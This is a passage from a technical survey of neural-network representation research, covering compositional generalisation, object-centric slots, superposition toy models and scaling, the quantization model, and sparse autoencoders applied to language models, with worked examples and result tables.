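They also changed the structure of the classifiers. The most heavily separated design uses an independent sub-network for each factor, which requires about 600% more parameters than an ordinary classifier. Camposampiero and colleagues developed a smaller design, Attribute Invariant Networks, which needs 16% more parameters than an ordinary classifier. They report a 23.43% improvement in accuracy over the baselines. Like the grid experiment, this is causal evidence, but the networks learned from labels for every relevant factor,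 which are rarely available outside artificial datasets.

In robotics, *GDLAM* (2026) compares models that learn a code for the action between two video frames, including some with a single undivided code and one that divides its code into four separate groups. The divided model had the lowest error on familiar data, and its error increased least on unfamiliar data. This is consistent with a benefit from separation, but the evidence comes from the divided model's own developers, and its advantage on familiar data suggests that it may have been a better model overall.

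### More data or more varied data

One reason to impose structure is that ordinary networks can fail to generalise to new combinations of factors even when they are trained on many more images. Uselis and colleagues tested this in 2025 with two factors that had three values each. Each value appeared in only one combination, as if all red objects were squares and all blue ones circles. They increased the number of training images from 7,500 to 30,000 on two of the datasets, and to as many as 120,000 on two others. Accuracy still fell by 60 to 80% on unseen combinations.

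When every red object in the training data is a square and every square is red, a network can get both labels right by detecting only the colour or only the shape. It can't learn which feature belongs to which label from more red squares.

Training on a larger share of the possible combinations helped much more. With less than about 10% of them, the networks performed at chance on unseen combinations. With 25% to 75%, a probe could read both factors perfectly from the representations, but the networks themselves were only 60 to 80% accurate on unseen combinations. With more than 75%, accuracy exceeded 90% on most datasets, and the representations became strongly additive and nearly orthogonal.

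Uselis and colleagues also prove that a readout needs training on only two combinations per factor value if the representation is already perfectly additive and the vectors for the values are sufficiently independent. For two factors with 20 values each, that is 40 combinations out of 400. But their networks developed a strongly additive representation only after training on most of the combinations. Imposing this structure by means other than ordinary training could therefore be useful where varied data are scarce.

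Large pretrained image models only partly solve the problem. CLIP and DINOv2 beat a network trained from scratch, but their accuracy on unseen combinations still improved when the readouts were trained on more varied combinations.

### Giving each object its own slot

When a scene contains several objects, the network must also keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Object-centric models represent the scene as a set of vectors called slots, ideally one for each object. Slot Attention, a common method, divides the parts of the image among the slots in a process similar to clustering, and each slot summarises its share. The model is trained to reconstruct the image, or another network's representation of it, from the slots.

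In an earlier test, *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) withheld ranges of properties such as colour or rotation for one object while training on all combinations for the others. An object-centric model reconstructed the unfamiliar objects better than a model without slots, but the images were simple.

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, used more complex images from three simulated worlds. They compared DINOv2, which represents an image as 256 patches, with a version that compresses those patches into seven slots. A transformer then answered questions about the image, using either two layers or five. In one world, CLEVRTex, shape, size and material define 192 possible objects. The researchers reserved 20% of these for testing and trained on up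 to 80%, always with 40,000 images. The accuracies on scenes of unseen objects were as follows:

| Share of objects in training | Patches, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | Patches, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

With the smaller readout, slots helped at every level of variety in the training data. The larger readout removed most of this advantage, and patches outperformed slots when the data were most varied. This resembles the result on reasoning puzzles, where a useful arrangement of information helped most before the readout had learned to solve the task without it. Slots also helped more when there were fewer training images.

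Switching from patches to slots improved accuracy most on CLEVRTex. In the other two worlds, it changed accuracy by −0.3 to +1.6 percentage points with the smaller readout and by −3.5 to +0.4 points with the larger one. The smaller size of the slot representation doesn't explain its advantage on CLEVRTex, because compressing the patches into seven vectors with an ordinary attention layer made accuracy worse.

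Variety in the training data had a bigger effect than slots. With patches and the larger readout, increasing the share of objects seen from 20% to 80% raised accuracy by 30 percentage points, while the largest gain from slots was 12.3 points. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the most varied training set as with 40,000 from the next most varied.

Slots may have had a limited effect because they separate objects from one another but don't have to separate the properties within an object, such as shape and material, and the test objects were new combinations of those properties. Even perfect separation of the properties would not have solved the problem. Kapl and colleagues trained a readout on the true properties of every object instead of an image model's representations. After training on 80% of the objects, it answered almost every question about unseen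 CLEVRTex objects correctly. After training on 20%, it struggled to reach 80% accuracy.

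## How many features a network can hold

A network can keep factors apart only if it has room for them. A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand words and word fragments, and far more people, places and ideas, but its layers have at most a few thousand dimensions. An m-dimensional space can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, the network would have to leave most features out.

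In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up traces of others, which researchers call interference. Each overlap can be small, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But interference adds up when many features are active at once, so superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The proof that a representation needs at least one dimension per factor doesn't rule out superposition, because the proof requires readouts to identify every combination of values, and superposition is less accurate on inputs with many active features.

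### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied when training produces superposition, using a network small enough to inspect completely. It compresses n feature values into m numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x is the list of feature values, h is the compressed representation and x′ is the attempted recovery. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is an adjustable offset called the bias. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

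Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. If only feature j is active, with a value of 1, the readout for feature i is the overlap Wᵢ · Wⱼ, before the bias and the ReLU change it.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the others, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, it does the same when every feature is always active. As the features become sparser, it stores more than m of them, and the less important features are the first to share dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance in the smallest networks, a feature switched abruptly between having no direction, sharing a dimension and having a dimension to itself.

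A network can sometimes reduce its error by having two features share one dimension instead of storing only one of them. In an example from the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), each feature is present with probability p and has a value of 1 when present. A network that stores only one feature is wrong about the other whenever it is present, so its expected error is p. A network can instead represent the features as +1 and −1 and use a ReLU to read each sign separately. This fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability p² and causes two errors, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005 if each feature is present 5% of the time, but increases it if each is present more than half the time.

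A linear readout of the shared dimension never explains more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network's own nonlinear layers could recover almost perfectly.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time. The five directions formed a regular pentagon. For directions of length one, every feature has the following overlaps with the other four:

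| Angle | Number of features | Overlap | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72° | 2 | 0.309 | 0.095 |
| 144° | 2 | −0.809 | 0.655 |

The four squared overlaps add up to 1.5. Elhage and colleagues calculate a feature's share of the dimensions by dividing its squared length by the sum of all squared overlaps along its direction, including its overlap with itself. Each feature therefore gets 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5 of a dimension, and the five features together use exactly two dimensions.

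When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference with the two features furthest from it. A negative bias can remove the positive interference with the two nearest. For example, if every direction has a squared length of 1.447 and the bias is −0.447, a single feature with value 1 gives the correct readout of 1, and all the others give 0. But the same bias distorts smaller values. A feature with value 0.5 gives a readout of only 0.28, so training has to balance removing interference against reading smaller values accurately.

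Two active features cause worse errors. Suppose that two features 144° apart both have value 1. With the same weights and bias, the readout is 0 for each of them and 0.45 for the feature between them, which is absent. This is a reasonable tradeoff when two or more features are active in only about 2% of inputs, but not if such combinations are common or important.

Some arrangements of features can lose information completely. If three features are represented by directions at 120° to one another, the directions cancel when all three features are equally active, and the representation is the same as when none is active.

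### Loss from omitted features and loss from interference

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how the number of stored features affects accuracy, using a version of the toy model with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They controlled how many features each network stored through weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Ordinary weight decay left most features with vectors close to zero. A reversed version pulled the vectors towards a length of one, and the network then stored nearly all the features.

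When a network stores only the most frequent features, its loss comes almost entirely from the features it leaves out and is proportional to their total frequency. Suppose the i-th most frequent feature appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, where α is greater than 1. If the network stores m features, the total frequency of the others is roughly proportional to m^(−(α−1)). When α is close to 1, there are so many rare features that storing a few more barely reduces the loss.

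When a network stores everything, the loss comes from interference. We can estimate it from two vectors of length one that point in random directions. Choose the axes so that the first vector is (1, 0, …, 0). The overlap is then the first coordinate of the second vector, u₁. The squares of that vector's coordinates add up to one:

u₁² + u₂² + … + u_m² = 1.

The squared overlap between two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m, because the squares of a unit vector's m coordinates sum to 1 and no coordinate is special. The readout of an inactive feature is wrong by roughly its overlap with an active one, and the loss is based on the square of that error, so the loss falls roughly as 1/m. Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions reduces the typical overlap from about 0.032 to 0.022 and halves the loss. Trained vectors are not random, but training can't improve on this by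 much, because in any set of far more than m unit vectors, some pair must overlap by at least about 1/√m.

The loss falls faster if a few features are much more frequent than the rest. At most about m²/2 vectors can all have equally small overlaps, and training seems to give these well-separated directions to the most frequent features and crowd the others together. If the crowded features cause most of the loss, the loss is proportional to their total frequency, which scales roughly as m^(−2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues measured exponents close to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so the loss falls faster than 1/m when α is above 1.5. They did not derive this rule.

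These formulas give the following reductions in loss from doubling the width:

| α | Only the most frequent features stored | All features stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |

The 1/m law held for different frequency distributions. In networks that stored every feature, the fitted exponent was 1.01 when frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly.

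At the same width, networks with more superposition had lower loss. This is causal evidence, because Liu and colleagues changed the number of stored features without changing the data. Ordinary weight decay might also raise the loss by shrinking the vectors of the features that remain. But in networks that stored few features, the loss was only slightly higher than the omitted features alone would produce, so this effect was probably small.

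### Measurements in language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the output layer, which has one vector per token. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts that loss also falls as 1/m.

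They fitted the models' losses with

L = C/m^a + L₀,

where L₀ covers everything unrelated to size, including the unpredictability of language itself. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would therefore remove about 47% of the first term, but a much smaller share of the total loss. From published results for Chinchilla, another family of language models, they inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

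Shi and colleagues object that the overlap measurements cover only the output layer. The intermediate layers, where a model would represent the state of a conversation or a story, might store features differently. The overlaps are also weak evidence by themselves, since random vectors would show the same 1/m pattern. The wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so the fit can't separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues accept that computation in the layers must contribute to the loss. They argue that this contribution should be similar in size to the one from representation, but they don't know how it depends on depth. The match with the toy model is encouraging, but it is a correlation across models that differ in several ways.

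### From partial to full representation

The networks in the 2025 experiments had an average of only one active feature per input. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same toy model with many more active features and found that storing every feature is not always the best solution. Their main experiment used 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active per input.

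In narrow networks, training gave some features vectors of substantial length and others vectors close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The networks always stored more than m features, and the number rose with width until they stored all of them. After that point, the loss fell approximately as 1/m, much faster than before.

Omitting a feature has a fixed cost. Storing it causes interference, which decreases as the network gets wider. Guo and colleagues estimate the width at which storing every feature becomes worthwhile by comparing these costs:

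m* ∼ E log(n/E).

Here E is the average number of active features, n is the total number, and the formula leaves out a constant factor of order one. With 50 active features out of 10,000, it gives about 265 dimensions. Increasing the total to 100,000 raises this to about 380, whereas doubling the active features to 100 and keeping the total at 10,000 raises it to about 460. The width a network needs depends much more on how many features are active at once than on the total number.

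For networks well above this width, Guo and colleagues predict a loss proportional to

(E²/mn) log(n/E).

Under the newer formula, going from 50 to 100 active features multiplies the loss by about 3.5. Liu and colleagues found that loss rises only in proportion to the number of active features, but they tested averages of at most seven or eight active features, and the newer formula assumes that many are active. When some features occur more often than others, the network needs to be wider to store them all, but its loss is lower.

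### Skills learned in order of frequency

Another theory explains the same decline in loss without any interference. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. Let the share of predictions that need the kth quantum be proportional to k^(−(β+1)). After a network has learned n quanta, its remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the total frequency of the others:

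Σ_{k>n} k^(−(β+1)) ≈ n^(−β)/β.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls as N^(−β), where N is the total number of parameters in the network. The calculation is essentially the same as the one for features left out of a network without superposition, with β in place of α − 1.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed this rule with β = 0.4. In each task, the network received 100 binary digits and had to decide whether three specific digits included an odd number of ones. Its error on each task stayed high for a while and then dropped suddenly. The drops came roughly in order of task frequency, and together they produced a smooth decline in the average loss. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in data designed to suit it.

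Language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues found that loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083, for the first six Pythia models, but the seventh and largest did not follow the trend. Loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at a certain model size. Loss on most tokens fell over several sizes, and they hypothesize that this is because those predictions depend on many quanta. Gradually decreasing interference could produce the same smooth curves.

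Matching one of these exponents is also only weak evidence for a theory, because the value probably depends on how the curve is fitted. Liu and colleagues found an exponent of 0.91 for width in a set of model families that includes Pythia. Width and parameter count are different scales, but most of the gap between this exponent and Pythia's exponent for parameter count probably comes from whether the fit includes a constant such as L₀.

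According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of parameter count but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. In the quantization model, the time needed to reach the nth quantum grows as n^(β+1). In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, it grows only in proportion to n under some common training methods. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. If so, a network can have partly learned a skill, and there may be no exact count of the skills it has learned.

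Quanta also include computations, which need more room than stored features do. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that detect whether both features in a pair are present. A network of width m can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with m. But a design with fixed depth and precision that has to work for any list of pairs can check only on the order of m²/log m pairs.

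The training objective also affects how many features a network can handle. In a 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When larger errors carried a heavier penalty, it spread the error almost evenly over all 100. Which solution is more accurate depends on whether complete failures on half of the features are worse than small errors on all of them.

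### Discrete and continuous codes in world models

Experiments with toy models measure how well a network recovers a list of features, a simpler task than predicting how a world will develop. In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) changed the form of a world model's internal code and measured how accurately the model predicted. They used three small grid worlds: an empty room, a room with walls to cross, and one where the agent needs a key to open a door.

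An encoder first learned to compress images of the world into a code. Then, with the encoder's weights fixed, a second network learned to predict the next code from the current code and the agent's action. One type of encoder produced ordinary continuous numbers. Another produced sparse continuous codes, in which most numbers are zero. The third produced several discrete symbols, each written as a one-hot code, which is a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. One-hot codes are close to the opposite of superposition because every value has its own coordinate.

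The training data were a million steps of random movement. To test a model, Meyer and colleagues ran the same behaviour for 30 steps in the real environment and in the model, and compared how often the agent ended up in each state. All the codes they tested did about equally well in the empty room, but the discrete code was more accurate in the room with walls, and its advantage was larger in the room with the key. The models with continuous codes rarely predicted that the agent would get through the gap in the wall, and they were poor at predicting when it would pick up the key or pass through the door. Picking up the key and opening the door were rare in the training data.

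The discrete code's advantage disappeared when the prediction network was large enough. All the codes then led to equally accurate models, so the continuous codes evidently contained the necessary information. The discrete code made that information easier for a small network to use, much as slots and disentangled coordinates helped small readouts most.

The experiment varied the form of the code and used the same training data for each type. The prediction networks were not identical, because the discrete models had an extra layer that converted symbols into vectors. Meyer and colleagues also compared two ways of representing the information from the same kind of discrete encoder. They attribute the improvement to the codes being binary and sparse rather than discrete. Sparsity alone was apparently not enough, because the sparse continuous codes failed on the same rare events as the ordinary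 continuous codes.

### More features at the same width

At a fixed width, storing more features makes a network more accurate on average, but only up to a point. Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition could help small models match larger ones, and their experiments support this for inputs with few active features. With an average of one active feature out of 10,240, the formula for the critical width gives only about nine dimensions, and nearly all their networks were wider. In narrower networks, or when more features are active at once, Guo and colleagues' approximation predicts that loss is lowest when the network omits some features, because storing them would add more error through interference than omitting them does. Storing more features also doesn't guarantee that the network can use them, and once a network stores every feature, widening it still improves its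 accuracy.

These results apply to test data with the same statistics as the training data. If a network is trained on inputs with 50 active features and tested on inputs with 100, it can't do better than an ideal network of the same width trained on inputs with 100, whose loss would be about 3.5 times as high as with 50. Unfamiliar combinations of features can therefore cause errors even when the network represents every individual feature.

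An attacker can exploit the same weakness with deliberately chosen inputs, because small changes to many features can add up in the readout of a single feature. According to Shi and colleagues, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes as superposition developed. In a separate experiment, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that networks with as many dimensions as classes learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks on them succeeded. These networks avoided interference because they had a dimension for every class, which is impossible when features outnumber dimensions.

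## Counting sparse features and testing them on new data

In a toy model of superposition, researchers choose the features, so they can count how many the network stores. Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's activations and inspect the dictionary of features it learns. We can then ask whether the dictionary's size indicates how many concepts the model has, and whether its contents describe the world better than raw activations do.

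Researchers train an SAE after the model and don't change the model's weights, so a larger dictionary can't make the model more accurate. An SAE can also miss or distort a feature that the model represents well.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An encoder turns an activation pattern x into a long list of numbers f, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

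Each number in f measures how active one dictionary entry is, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction the entry adds to the reconstruction. Researchers call the entries latents to distinguish them from the model's own features.

The function σ keeps most latents at zero. In the simplest version it is a ReLU, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n),

where the second term penalises activity. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU, another version, sets a value to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that latent.

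Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three latents, with the directions (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "square" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "large". For simplicity, the encoder uses these directions as its weights and has no biases. For the activation (2, 1), the encoder computes 2 for red, 1 for square and −2 for large, and the ReLU changes the −2 to 0. The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0) and 1 × (0, 1), which gives exactly (2, 1). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.3, all from the penalty. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 would keep only red and reconstruct the activation as (2, 0), with a squared error of 1.

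The reconstruction can also fail without any such limit. If red and large are both present with a value of 1, the activation is (0.4, −0.8). The encoder computes 0.4 for each instead of 1, because their directions partly cancel.

### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity penalty affects which latents an SAE learns. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a blue square takes two active latents if the dictionary has one for each colour and one for each shape, but only one if it has a latent for each combination. If the two directions are perpendicular and each has a value of 1, the pair adds 2 to the penalty, while a single latent pointing along their sum adds only √2, or about 1.41. If the dictionary is large enough, training therefore favours latents for combinations, even if the network represents colour and shape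 separately.

Feature splitting occurs when several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent in a smaller one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Such splitting is easy to recognise and may be useful, but it changes the number of features counted.

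Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when one feature always accompanies another, as "starts with S" accompanies the word "short". Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it with artificial activations made from four perpendicular features and an SAE with exactly four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the researchers changed the data so that feature 1 appeared only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped responding when feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 came to represent the sum of both directions. This let the SAE reconstruct both features accurately with one active latent instead of two. One latent therefore missed some occurrences of the feature it appeared to represent, even though the SAE had the right number of latents.

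The same thing happened in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. One latent responded to most tokens that begin with S but not to "short", which activated a latent for variants of that word instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to a linear probe's direction for "starts with S" as the general latent's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" latent, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply. Removing only the part of it perpendicular to the probe's direction had no significant effect.

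The model therefore represented the first letter of "short" and used it. The error was in the SAE, and anyone who relied on the "starts with S" latent would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked this information. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of published ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as a linear probe.

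### Dictionaries of different sizes

If a model had a definite number of features, we might expect a dictionary to stop improving once it had a latent for each one. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. The reconstruction error fell with every doubling in dictionary size, from 2.72 with the smallest to 1.63 with 6,144 latents and 1.14 with the largest. The average number of active latents stayed between about 35 and 44.

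To find out what the extra latents did, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the error falls when a latent is added, that latent supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates something already there and has to replace its counterparts instead of joining them. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified the latents by the cosine between their directions. For GPT-2, they treated a latent as new if its cosine with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

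By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no close match among the 768 latents in the smallest dictionary. The smallest dictionary had therefore missed information that was in the model. Many of the other latents were more specific versions of latents in the smallest dictionary, and some resembled several of those at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

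Leask and colleagues then tried to break the latents of the 49,152-latent dictionary into parts. They trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of those latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Many of the meta-SAE's latents resembled those that an SAE of similar size learned directly from GPT-2.

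The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Its decomposition also doesn't show that GPT-2 assembles "Einstein" from these parts, since a second sparse autoencoder has the same bias towards sparse descriptions as the first. But it is good evidence that latents in a large dictionary can be broken down further. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic units, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they leave open whether such units exist.

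### Dictionaries of the same size

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs shared just 30% of their latents.

Low overlap between SAEs could mean that they learned noise or that they described the same structure in different ways. To distinguish these explanations, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, though many reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group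 in almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the models and SAE sizes were different.

The unstable latents mattered less. They tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, and were active less than half as often as the stable ones. To compensate for this lower activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less.

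Although individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, the subspace they spanned was similar from one dictionary to the next. A VAE has the same ambiguity when it could describe images either by size and brightness or by their sum and difference, because both pairs of coordinates cover the same plane. The unstable latents effectively occupied about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so some overlap would occur by chance. But Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data with known features, where SAEs recovered the right subspace but not the individual features in it. Much of the disagreement between dictionaries may therefore come from how SAEs divide the subspace into directions rather than from changes in the model's representation.

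Counting the latents that two dictionaries share also requires a definition of "the same". In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare latents by their directions, by the inputs that activate them, and by how removing them changes the model's output. They prove that the first two criteria can give opposite results. Two latents can have identical directions but never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together.

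Their alternative to a yes-or-no match is based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest cost. Each latent gets mass in proportion to its average squared activation. An algorithm then finds a way to move all the mass from one dictionary to the other, favoring moves between latents that respond to similar inputs. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two latents from different dictionaries both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The algorithm moved 98.75% of the first latent's mass to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's mass, so the first latent was almost entirely contained in the second, which also covered something else.

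These percentages depend on the text used for the comparison and on a setting that controls how widely the algorithm spreads each latent's mass. For the same five dictionaries, the average cost of moving the mass was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals, though larger models showed no consistent difference. The method can describe how two dictionaries correspond, but it doesn't count the model's concepts.

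### Sparse latents against ordinary probes

SAE latents might still help with prediction even if their number is arbitrary. Since the encoder computes them from the activations, they can't contain any information about the input that the activations lack. They could only help by making relevant information easier to find, as one-hot codes did for small prediction networks.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this classifier with five methods that used the raw activations, including logistic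 regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

They expected latents to help most when the training data were poor, and tested four such conditions:

- between 2 and 1,024 training examples
- classes in unequal proportions, with 5% to 95% of examples positive
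- up to half of the training labels flipped at random
- eight sets of test data that differed systematically from the training data, for example through translation or altered names.

Trying many versions of a method and reporting the one with the best test score would exaggerate its value. Where possible, Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used separate validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the resulting test scores. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes lowered the average score slightly. Including them didn't meaningfully improve the average with few examples or unequal classes either. Validation data were not a reliable guide when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, so the researchers compared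 an SAE probe directly with ordinary logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both conditions.

Dictionary size made little difference, even though it ranged from about 16,000 latents to about a million. SAEs that allowed more latents to be active at once did better, as did probes that used more latents.

A latent for "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues also removed latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task, which improved results on two of the changed datasets by 0.024 and 0.052. Most of the loss remained, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause.

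Ordinary probes of the same activations usually generalized better to changed data than the selected latents did, so the model's representation can't be the only problem. The activations contained information in a form that carried over to the new data, but the latents captured it less well. For "living room", we can't tell whether the model has a representation shared by both languages that the SAE missed or split up.

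A latent had an advantage in one case. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of a sample of the labels. On these disputed sentences, a classifier that used a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote much more often than ordinary logistic regression did, perhaps because a classifier with a single input is less able to learn mistaken labels. Over all the sentences, however, the two were about equally accurate.

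Kantamneni and colleagues warn that probing is only a proxy for general usefulness, and that even a perfect list of the model's features might give a probe only a small advantage.

### Recognising unanswerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract property, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They trained on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, which pairs passages with questions, and searched the 131,000 latents of Gemma 2 SAEs for the best predictors of answerability. On new SQuAD examples, the best latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. The comparison is uneven because a linear probe fits a weight for every dimension, while a classifier based on one latent fits only a scale and an offset.

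They then tested the same latents and probes on four other kinds of question:

| Test data | SQuAD-trained latents | SQuAD-trained linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short passages with questions like SQuAD's | A few match the probe | Fairly accurate |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | Poor | Uneven |
| Equations, some with an unknown variable | Several highly accurate | Highly accurate |
| Ages of real and invented celebrities | A few fairly accurate | Poor |

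These results are for the later of two layers, and most were worse at the earlier one. Training on the yes-or-no questions instead of SQuAD often made both latents and probes perform much worse on other data. Combining several latents improved accuracy on familiar data but not on unfamiliar data.

Part of the failure came from how Heindrich and colleagues selected latents. When they searched the earlier layer separately for each kind of question, they found good latents for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the SQuAD search had picked different ones.

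Another possible cause is that the model has no general "answerable" feature to find, because it recognises an unsolvable equation and an unfamiliar name in different ways. The linear probes' mixed results would fit this explanation, but they could also have arisen because the probes learned peculiarities of SQuAD.

### Why a readout can fail on a new combination

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for why both linear probes and SAEs fail in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. Even if a network stores each feature as a direction, superposition can fit more features into a layer than it has dimensions. There may then be no weighted sum of activations that reads a feature correctly for every combination of active features. Ignoring constant factors, they estimate that recovering 100 active features out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a suitable nonlinear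 method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical language model's layer has 4,096 dimensions, which by these estimates is enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one.

Their smallest example stores three variables in two dimensions, with at most two active at once. If we use the earlier directions for red, large and square, the training data include large red objects and large squares, but no red squares. Each feature has a value between 0 and 1.

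Suppose a linear probe tests whether red is above 0.5. With the weights (1, −0.75), red contributes its full value to the probe's score, large contributes −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, and square contributes −0.75 times its value. In training, square never appears with red, so the score equals the value of red when red is present and is never positive when red is absent. The probe therefore classifies every training example correctly. But a red square with both values at 1 gets a score of 0.25, which is below the 0.5 threshold, so the probe classifies it as not red.

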